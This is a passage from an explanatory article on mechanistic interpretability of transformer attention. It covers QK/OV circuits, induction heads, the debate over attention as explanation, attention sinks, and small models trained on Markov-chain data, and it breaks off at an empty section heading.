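# Whether transformer attention performs selective, structured computation over learned features

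## What an attention head computes and what is in dispute

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one place in the text to another. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights.

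Researchers agree on the arithmetic of this step but disagree about what it amounts to after training. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token across a huge body of text and adjusting its parameters to improve the predictions, so its abilities come from patterns in that text. On one view, attention only exploits surface regularities, meaning which tokens tend to occur together or follow each other. On the other, some of it is structured computation, meaning an operation defined over roles or relations that gives the right result whichever tokens fill them. "Find where this name occurred before and return the word after it" is one such operation, because it works the same way for every name. This question is narrower than the public argument over whether language models merely imitate text, and experiments on models' internals bear directly on it.

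### Tokens, the residual stream and features

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, often at around 50,000 tokens. Common words have their own tokens, and rarer ones split into pieces, sometimes oddly. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph.

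A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for examining and changing language models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the effect of both kinds of layer as an addition. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

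Because of this design, what one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a much later layer can use it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single attention head typically works in 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the residual stream. One direction might represent "this word is plural" and another "this token comes right after a comma". The further the residual stream vector extends along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Models appear to store more features than the stream has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it is one reason they can't read the features directly from the vector's components.

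### From scores to weights

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. From the stream at every position a head computes three vectors. The query describes what the current position needs to match, the key describes what a position offers for matching, and the value carries what that position passes on if the head selects it. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with the layer and head labels left out, the head's weights $A$ and its output $h$ are

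$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad h = A\,(xW_V)\,W_O .$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, with one row for each position. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned during training and then stay the same for every text. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in the head, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The mask $M$ prevents each position from attending to later ones. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. The table of these weights is the attention pattern.

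Suppose, for example, that a head works in two dimensions, the first representing "name of a person" and the second "name of a place". Three earlier tokens have the keys (2, 0) for "Anna", (1, 1) for "Jordan", which can be either, and (0, 2) for "Paris". At a position where a person's name would fit, the query is (2, 0). Without the scaling, the scores are 4 for "Anna", 2 for "Jordan" and 0 for "Paris". Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 63, gives weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The head uses these weights to mix the three value vectors, so its output consists mostly of the value vector for "Anna".

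At another position, where a place would fit, the query is (0, 2). The scores are now 0, 2 and 4, and "Paris" receives a weight of 0.87. The matrices and the three keys have not changed. The order reversed because the residual stream at the current position is different.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A position that scores 2 higher than another receives about 7.4 times as much weight, whatever the two scores are. If training had made all the scores twice as large (8, 4 and 0), the top position would have received a weight of 0.98. The same formula can therefore let a head pick out a single token or average over many. The weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text matches, so some position always receives weight, whether or not its information is useful.

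The formula guarantees that the weights depend on the input, but not that a trained head uses this dependence for anything, or that its keys and queries represent properties as clear-cut as "person" and "place".

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues, a group at the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs. Queries and keys matter only through their dot product, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ combine into one matrix, $W_{QK}$, and the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ before scaling. This is the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices combine in the same way into the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position and writes to the stream once it attends there. (The QK formula also lets researchers split a score into contributions from pairs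 of features.)

A thought experiment with two runs of a model shows that the two circuits are separate. The first run records every attention pattern. The second holds those patterns fixed, so only the OV circuits act. If the model has only attention layers, the second run's outputs are a linear function of the input tokens, apart from a normalisation step that the analysis sets aside. The model's nonlinearity therefore comes entirely from how the attention patterns are computed.

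With this tool, Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers that have a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. In these models, the QK and OV circuits each reduce to a table of about 2.5 billion entries, one for every pair of tokens. Together the two tables store rules called skip-trigrams, such as the rule that "mind" becomes more likely to come next if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in". Most heads used most of their capacity for a crude kind of copying, in which a token that has already appeared becomes more likely wherever it could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues measured a significant degree of copying in 10 of the 12 heads in one model, though they do not regard their measure as conclusive.

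Skip-trigrams are nearly pure surface regularities. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the QK circuit can link "in" and "at" to "keep", and the OV circuit can link "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but no part of the head processes all three tokens together. The attention weights depend usefully on the input, but the head has learned a list of word associations.

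### The induction head

Heads in a second attention layer can use the outputs of heads in the first, which makes a different kind of operation possible. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use this mostly to form what they named induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

For example, a model might read the text "Dana Whitlock phoned. Later Dana", with each word and the full stop as one token. A good guess for the next token is "Whitlock", and the model reaches it through two heads in succession.

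In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies the previous token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The copy occupies a different part of the residual stream from the current token's identity, so the position holds both.

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the last position from the token there, "Dana". It computes its keys from the marks rather than the tokens at those positions, and only one mark matches the query.

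| Position | Token | Mark from the first-layer head | Illustrative score for the query "Dana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | none (start of text) | 0 |
| 2 | Whitlock | follows "Dana" | 6 |
| 3 | phoned | follows "Whitlock" | 0 |
| 4 | . | follows "phoned" | 0 |
| 5 | Later | follows "." | 0 |
| 6 | Dana | follows "Later" | 0 |

With these invented scores, softmax gives position 2 a weight of about 0.99. The head's OV circuit then copies the identity of the token at position 2, which raises the probability of "Whitlock".

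At the same position, the QK circuit uses only the mark, which concerns the neighbouring token, and the OV circuit uses only the word "Whitlock". The procedure is not specific to Dana or Whitlock, so if the text had been "blue seven phoned. Later blue", the same matrices would have raised the probability of "seven". A single layer of the standard design cannot do this, because its keys contain only each token's own identity and position.

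Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens that were then repeated. These sequences contain no clues about which words usually go together, but the heads still attended to the right positions. They also checked the heads' matrices. If a head matches identical tokens and copies what it finds, the relevant parts of both its circuits should tend to map a token onto itself. The share of a matrix's eigenvalues that are positive is a rough measure of this tendency, and the induction heads scored near the maximum on both circuits.

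Researchers still find induction heads in much the same way. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test text of 50 random tokens repeated once. A head's induction score is the average attention weight it places, during the repeat, on the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. Every head that scores above 0.3 counts as an induction head, and some with lower scores may too. These scores are continuous, so the number of induction heads in a model depends partly on the threshold a researcher chooses.

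Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this mechanism, one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the position right after it. This requires position information in the residual stream, but most recent models apply that information to queries and keys during attention instead of adding it to the stream at the start.

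### How experiments test what a head does

An attention pattern shows where a head attends. To learn whether that matters, researchers have to intervene.

Ablation removes a component's output to test whether the model depends on it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) ablates an attention head by replacing its output with zeros while leaving the queries, keys and softmax unchanged. The experimenters then do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads, because almost any damage makes a network somewhat worse. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task without their induction heads, and a model with 3 billion dropped severely but stayed above chance. Removing other heads had little effect. Some researchers use the head's average output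 instead of zeros, since later layers may never have received a zero vector in training. Ablation can also understate a head's importance if another head does similar work and compensates for the loss.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input to see how the model's output changes. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) use a variant in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They take prompts with ten worked examples of a task, shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and then insert a head's average activation from intact prompts. If the correct answer becomes more probable, that head carries information about the task. Heads that score highly on this test are called function-vector heads.

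Steering means strengthening or weakening a chosen feature inside the model and observing how the output changes. If a direction represents plural subjects, adding it to the model's activations should make plural verbs more likely. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that helps find such directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which partly undoes the overlap caused by superposition.

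### What Olsson and colleagues measured and claimed

The two-layer models were tiny and had no feed-forward layers. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues, from the same group at Anthropic, asked whether induction heads also matter in models of realistic size. They defined an induction head purely by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output has to make the token it attends to more likely.

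They wanted to explain in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near the beginning. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations.

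In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Loss was lower on tokens late in a text than on early ones, and this gap grew from under 0.15 nats (natural-log units) to about 0.4, then stayed there. At the larger gap, the models typically gave a correct late token about 1.5 times the probability of a correct early one, up from at most 1.16 times. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither in-context learning nor induction heads.

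To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear alongside it, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the previous token. This gives a head in any layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without the change. Ablating induction heads in small models also supported a causal link, and in small attention-only models it removed almost all in-context learning. The paper has no ablations for its full-scale models.

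They also found that some heads that passed the test on random tokens did looser matching too. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one such head attended from a sentence in French or German to the matching next word in an earlier version of the sentence in another language. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the digit stood for one of four combinations (month or colour, then animal or fruit). It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination, compared with at most about a quarter if its attention were spread evenly.

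"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. It rates its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large ones. The most serious rival explanation it gives is that models may be learning to combine heads across layers in general at that point in training, with induction heads as only the most visible product.

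Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning in the more usual way, as accuracy on a new task after a few examples in the prompt. Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced that accuracy. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters did about as well as after removing random heads. On the older measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division of roles in three newer models. The induction head still holds up as a mechanism, but it now looks like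 a secondary explanation of how large models pick up a task from examples. However, Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training.

### Statistical training and structured computation

A model can be both "statistical" and "structured", although people often contrast the two, as if a model trained on text statistics could only contain more statistics. "Statistical" describes the training objective, which rewards good next-token prediction on average. That objective leaves open how the trained network makes its predictions, which is what "structured" describes.

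Names, phrases and pieces of code recur in ordinary text, and a network that predicts these repetitions lowers its loss. It could store associations between particular tokens, as the one-layer models did, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, many of which hardly ever occur in training. A single circuit that matches and copies tokens works for all of these pairs.

Induction heads seem to form to the extent that prediction requires copying and nothing else in the network does the copying. According to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), highly repetitive training data, mostly LaTeX and XML files, makes induction heads form considerably faster. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component that copies from the context. On its test, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads, and models with the copying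 component had 4.

The resulting rule predicts that a sequence that has begun to repeat will keep repeating, which is sometimes wrong. Olsson and colleagues looked at the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then, for the first time, before "Potter". Models got worse at predicting that "Potter" once their induction heads had formed, because they now predicted "Dursley". The error comes from following the pattern in this particular text, so we wouldn't particularly expect it from a store of general word associations.

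None of this shows that a given head is structured. The same prediction objective produced both the skip-trigram tables and the induction heads, so we can't tell from the objective which of the two a head resembles.

### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that attention performs selective, structured computation can mean any of three things, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

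The weakest claim, input dependence, is that attention weights vary with the text in ways that improve the model's predictions. The attention formula guarantees only that the weights can vary. If the claim is true, replacing the computed weights with a fixed pattern would make the model's predictions worse.

The feature-matching claim is that attention scores depend on properties the model has learned to represent. A head that always attends one position back does not need any such property, and a head that links "in" to "keep" needs only the identities of the two tokens. The property "follows Dana" is not part of any token's identity, so an earlier head has to compute it from the context.

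The most demanding claim is that the same operation works whatever the tokens are, which is what "structured" means in the definition at the start. Success on familiar text is poor evidence for this claim, because memorised associations work best there. A better test uses combinations that the model cannot have memorised, which is why repeated random tokens are important in this research. Olsson and colleagues observe that induction heads largely separate the token they match from the token they copy. They allow that some heads may specialise in certain kinds of token, so even results on random tokens call for some caution.

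A head can satisfy one of these claims without the others. The previous-token head is general in that it works for every token, but its weights hardly depend on what the text contains. The head behind "keep … in mind" depends on the input but is not general. The translating head is a good example of feature matching because it matches on something like meaning, but a few sentences in three languages cannot show that it would work on every sentence.

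The induction head satisfies all three on repeated random tokens and is the clearest case so far, though there it performs only a very simple operation, checking whether two tokens are identical and copying a third. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some heads in large models perform a similar induction over abstract variables instead of tokens, which would be a much stronger form of generality. Evidence from ordinary language models is needed to establish whether their heads do anything similar, and how often.

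## What attention patterns show when read directly, and how they mislead

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect from an ordinary language model. A researcher runs text through the model, records each head's attention weights and looks for regularities. Early studies of trained transformers did this and found the first signs that some heads specialise.

### Heads that follow grammatical relations

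In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined BERT, a Google model trained mainly to fill in words hidden from a text. BERT doesn't mask later positions, so its heads can attend in both directions. The version they studied has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Its training data contained no labels for subjects, verbs or objects.

Many heads had simple attention patterns. On 1,000 Wikipedia passages, four heads placed more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five placed more than half on the next one. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that a single word rarely received more than a tenth of it.

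Clark and colleagues tested whether attention heads pick out grammatical relations, using Wall Street Journal sentences in which annotators had marked the relations between words. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the attention head's prediction and checked it against the annotation. They compared the results with those of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word to the right, using the distance that worked best for each relation.

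| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Best fixed distance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |

Most of these relations had a different best head, and no single head did well on grammar overall. Across all relations, the best head reached 34.5% accuracy, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

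The direct-object result is hard to explain by position alone, but a fixed-distance baseline is a weak comparison. A head that attended from every noun to the nearest earlier verb would probably also beat the baseline's 40%, and it would not need to represent anything about objects. Clark and colleagues did not compare individual heads with a grammatical rule of this kind.

The baselines were stronger for coreference, the task of finding which earlier phrase a word or phrase refers back to. One attention head picked a correct earlier phrase 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest candidate, 52% for choosing the nearest candidate with the same main word, and 69% for a four-step system of hand-written rules. On phrases built around common nouns, the head did better than word matching (58% against 40%), perhaps because it also matched synonyms. If so, its attention scores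 depended on something closer to meaning than to token identity, as the feature-matching claim requires.

Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier to reconstruct whole sentence structures from the weights of all 144 heads and standard word vectors. It linked 77% of words correctly, compared with 30% when the attention came from a BERT with mostly random parameters and 58% for a network given only the word vectors and the distances between words. BERT's attention patterns therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information. But the added classifier combined that information, so the result doesn't show whether BERT does anything similar when it predicts a word.

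### The argument over attention as explanation

Researchers often displayed attention weights as a heatmap over a text and took the darkest words as the reason for the model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their models were recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks read a text word by word in both directions and build a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, which the model uses to classify the text.

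If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of which words matter. Jain and Wallace compared the weights' ranking of words with rankings from two such measures, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in each word (its gradient) and the change in the output after deleting the word. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Attention and gradients scored about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on messages about baseball and hockey.

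Jain and Wallace tested whether changing a trained model's attention weights changes its prediction, as it should if the weights explain the prediction. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each text, keeping the rest of the model fixed, and the output often barely changed. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the model put its largest weight on "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave practically the same output. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are near-certain signs of the disease and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

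Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had given themselves too much freedom by setting the weights by hand, separately for each text. A real model computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. A text of 179 words has 179 weights and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many settings give the same result. Finding a second set of weights also doesn't show that the first is meaningless.

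In their own tests, they first checked whether the models needed attention at all by retraining each one with equal weights on every word, which directly tests input dependence. On three of six tasks, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01. The largest drop was on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. On tasks where equal weights do just as well, we can't learn much about attention by shuffling the learned weights.

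Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked on all four tasks they kept, so they accepted that very different attention can accompany the same predictions. However, the alternative attention patterns were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found by searching separately for each text.

They also gave both kinds of weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original weights, unlike the imitator's, had picked out words that are informative in themselves. On one of the four tasks, classifying types of anaemia, the two sets of weights did equally well.

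The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that we can't infer from a heatmap that the model made its prediction because it attended to the dark words. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights can still carry real information about the text. They distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. Their results only weakly support treating attention weights as faithful explanations. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and similarly found that attention "noisily predicts" which parts of the input matter but is far from a reliable indicator.

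These numbers do not carry over directly to language models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many heads in many layers. But part of the criticism still applies. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arose because the weights were displayed over single words but applied to vectors that already mixed information from the whole text. When they used a simpler network that kept each word's vector separate, agreement with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. In a transformer, the residual stream at each position also contains information from other positions after the first attention layer. A large weight on the position of "waste" is a weight on everything stored there, which may have little to do with the word.

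### A task that many patterns can solve

Nobody knows all the ways a transformer could predict ordinary text. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task simple enough to work them out. The model reads the start of a sequence from a Dyck language and predicts what comes next. A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. In the bounded version, brackets can nest only to a fixed depth. After "[()", for example, the next bracket can either open a new pair or be "]", which closes the first one.

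A programmer would track open brackets with a stack, a list that gains an item when a bracket opens and loses its latest item when one closes. The corresponding attention pattern would put most of the weight on the last bracket still open, which is the first bracket in "[()". Earlier work reported heads like this, and they are easy to read as a learned parsing rule.

Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can do without such a head. They considered models with two layers in which the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth. Write $s(q,k)$ for the second layer's attention score between a current bracket $q$ and an earlier bracket $k$. Under some technical conditions, a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy

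$$s(q,o)-s(q,c)=s(q',o)-s(q',c)$$

for every opening bracket $o$ with its matching closing bracket $c$, and for any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ that leave at least one bracket open. In words, the gap between the scores of a matching pair must not depend on which bracket is attending to them. With suitable value vectors and feed-forward layers, this condition is also enough for optimal prediction.

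A completed pair of brackets has no bearing on what comes next, so its two contributions to the head's output must cancel. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders from thousands of completed pairs would add up and obscure which bracket is still open. The value vectors of a pair can cancel if they point in opposite directions and their lengths make up for the difference in attention weight. For example, if the closing bracket always scores 2 higher than the opening one, it receives about 7.4 times the weight, so the opening bracket's value vector must be about 7.4 times as long. These fixed lengths produce cancellation only if the score gap is the same for every pair.

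The condition barely constrains the pattern as a whole, since even equal weights on all positions satisfy it. With equal weights on "[()", attention adds up the three value vectors. Those of "(" and ")" cancel, leaving a vector in the direction that represents an open "[", from which a feed-forward layer can predict "]". Wen and colleagues proved that a model with uniform attention can generate sequences of any length correctly, and the uniform-attention models they trained exceeded 99% accuracy.

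A transformer can handle nested brackets, whatever their sequence, even when its attention weights do not depend on the content at all. The OV circuit and the feed-forward layers carry out the structured computation, so a featureless attention pattern is not evidence that the model lacks a rule.

Training might still favour readable patterns, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on similar sequences, but most of their second-layer patterns did not resemble a stack. The researchers also compared patterns across 40 training runs that started from different random parameters, summing the squared differences between attention weights on one sequence of 16 brackets. The average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models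 without it, compared with 2.85 for pairs of random patterns.

Two results limit what we can conclude from this variety. When the first layer supplied only type and depth, as in the theorem, the average difference fell to 0.24. The theorem permits a huge range of patterns in that setting, but runs with different starting points produced similar ones. The patterns still changed with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded its information. The trained models also did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not fully learned the general rule. An extra training term that pushed them towards the balance condition improved accuracy on these longer sequences.

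A readable attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy a sequence of brackets, which doesn't require attention because the residual stream already holds the current token. The model was right more than 90% of the time, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. Anyone who saw only that pattern would guess that the task had something to do with closing brackets.

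### Attention sinks

In large language models, much of the attention goes to a position that seems unrelated to the task. An attention sink is a position that receives a disproportionate share of the weight from other positions. It is usually the first token of the text, although it can be elsewhere (*Surgery*, 2026).

Clark and colleagues had already seen something similar in BERT, which receives a separator token after each passage of text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to separators, when an even spread would have given them about 1/64. For example, one head linked direct objects to their verbs, and words other than nouns, to which this function did not apply, mostly attended to a separator. They suggested that attending to a separator was a way for a head to do nothing. To check, they measured how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's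 predictions. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators became high, changing that attention had very little effect.

A head can attend heavily to a position that contributes almost nothing to its output, because the attention weights must sum to one but a value vector can be very short. Suppose a head places 0.9 of its weight on a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on a verb whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the weighted sum and the verb contributes one of length 0.5, but a heatmap of the weights would show almost nothing except the first token.

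The first token is a convenient place to put unused attention weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the causal mask lets every later position attend to the first token but lets the first token attend only to itself, so no other token can change the information stored there. If a model begins every text with the same start marker, the residual stream at that position is identical for every text and carries no information about the current one.

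In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue from theory and experiments that sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and too much blending over many layers would make the positions hard to tell apart. A head that puts most of its weight on the first token adds little information from the others. On this account, the size of the weight matters even if the model doesn't use the first token's content, because it controls how much the head takes from other positions.

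Researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, cites work describing the sink as an implicit way of doing nothing, and a more recent analysis arguing that it holds structured, global information that shapes the output. Sinks in these models can also form on uninformative image patches, not only on a fixed start marker. Researchers have to test whether a given sink carries information in the particular model they are studying.

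Sinks also affect how we should read the grammar results. Clark and colleagues left out BERT's special tokens when they picked the word with the largest weight, although they report that this made little difference for most heads. Their score counts only which remaining word gets the most weight, so a head can score well on a relation even when that weight is small.

### What a pattern can support

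An attention pattern shows directly where a head attends on the texts examined. If a description of that behavior holds across many texts and fits better than plausible alternatives, it is reasonable to expect it to hold on similar text. Patterns can therefore help researchers decide which heads to study in a model that may have thousands. However, many heads have patterns that nobody can interpret from the tokens alone.

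A heatmap shows where a head attends, but not why. In the induction example, it would show a large weight on the word "Whitlock" but not the feature "follows Dana", which is what the query matched. For the direct-object head, we could separate two explanations with a sentence such as "She gave the man who laughed a book". A head that tracks objects should attend from "book" to "gave", while a head that finds the nearest earlier verb should attend to "laughed". Test sentences like this can rule out explanations, but they can't identify the features in the query and key that produced the score.

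An attention pattern also doesn't establish that the rest of the model uses what the head copies. The copying model, for example, had a neat pattern of attention to closing brackets that it didn't need. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of this research, therefore treats attention patterns as a source of hypotheses to be tested by interventions such as ablation.

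## Small models trained on data with known statistics

Researchers can generate every training sequence with a simple random process whose statistics they know exactly. They can then compare a small model's predictions with those of specific counting methods. With ordinary text, they don't know the best possible prediction or all the ways a model could arrive at it.

### Two ways to count

Suppose a model has read the sequence a b a a b a b a and has to predict the next token. It could count how often each token has occurred. There are five a's and three b's, so the estimated probability of a is 5/8.

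Since the current token is an a, a second method is to count only the tokens that followed the earlier a's. Three of those four tokens were b, so this method gives b a probability of 3/4, whereas the first method favours a different token.

Both results are surface statistics, one about single tokens and one about pairs. But computing the pair statistic takes a structured operation, because the model has to find every earlier occurrence of the current token, whatever that token is, and average over what followed. An induction head can do this because it attends to every position that the first-layer head has marked as following the current token.

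| Position | Token | Mark from the first-layer head | Weight for the query "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none (start of text) | 0 |
| 2 | b | follows "a" | 1/4 |
| 3 | a | follows "b" | 0 |
| 4 | a | follows "a" | 1/4 |
| 5 | b | follows "a" | 1/4 |
| 6 | a | follows "b" | 0 |
| 7 | b | follows "a" | 1/4 |
| 8 | a | follows "b" | 0 |

The four matching positions have equal scores, so softmax gives them equal weights, and averaging their tokens amounts to counting them. The positions hold b, a, b and b, so the output is three parts b to one part a. If the next token were b, the same matrices would select positions 3, 6 and 8, which all hold a.

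This head computes only pair statistics, but they are the statistics of the current text. The model may never have seen that text before, so it can't have stored them during training.

### How models learn to count pairs

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) studies a task that consists entirely of this kind of counting. Each sequence came from a Markov chain over two or three possible tokens, a random process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Every sequence used a new chain with randomly drawn probabilities, so a model could do well only by estimating those probabilities from the sequence itself.

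They drew the probabilities so that every possible set was equally likely. In that case a very good estimate adds one imaginary occurrence to each count:

$$P(\text{next}=j \mid \text{current}=i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times any token has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of possible tokens. In the example above, b gets a probability of $(3+1)/(4+2)$, or 2/3, instead of 3/4. The correction matters most early in a sequence, when a single occurrence would otherwise give a probability of 1.

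The models had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. At first they gave every token the same probability. Their error then dropped quickly, and their predictions began to resemble those based on single-token counts. After a long plateau, the error suddenly dropped again, and from then on the predictions closely followed the counts of token pairs. In a model with one attention layer, the second drop never occurred.

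By the end of training, the two layers had the attention patterns of an induction head, as in the table. The evidence also includes the model's predictions, which matched those of the pair-counting method.

To understand the plateau, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with only two learned parts, a list of weights on how far back to attend and a matrix that compares tokens. The model counts pairs if it attends one step back and its matrix is the identity, which matches each token only with itself, and it counts single tokens if it attends to the current position and its matrix treats all tokens as matching. At the start of training, the matrix is pushed towards the identity, but the distance weights get almost no useful signal until the matrix has changed. In a full transformer, the matrix corresponds to the second attention layer and the distance weights to the first, so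 the first layer learns little until the second has begun to change.

Learning to use single-token counts seems to delay learning to use pair counts. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where single-token counts carry no information, the models learned pair counting sooner and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. On chains that depend on the last two tokens, models with three heads per layer moved from single-token to pair to triple counts, while models with one head per layer never got beyond pairs.

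*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised form of training produces a mechanism similar to an induction head when the next token depends on several earlier ones. The model has a feed-forward layer between two attention layers. After training, the first attention layer copies nearby tokens to each position, the feed-forward layer keeps those that help predict the next token, and the second attention layer compares the resulting features. The feed-forward layer learns first, then each first-layer head comes to attend to one earlier position, and finally the second attention layer becomes more selective in its comparisons. The proof applies to a simplified transformer whose first-layer heads attend by distance alone, so it doesn't guarantee the same outcome in a standard language model.

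### Choosing which earlier token matters

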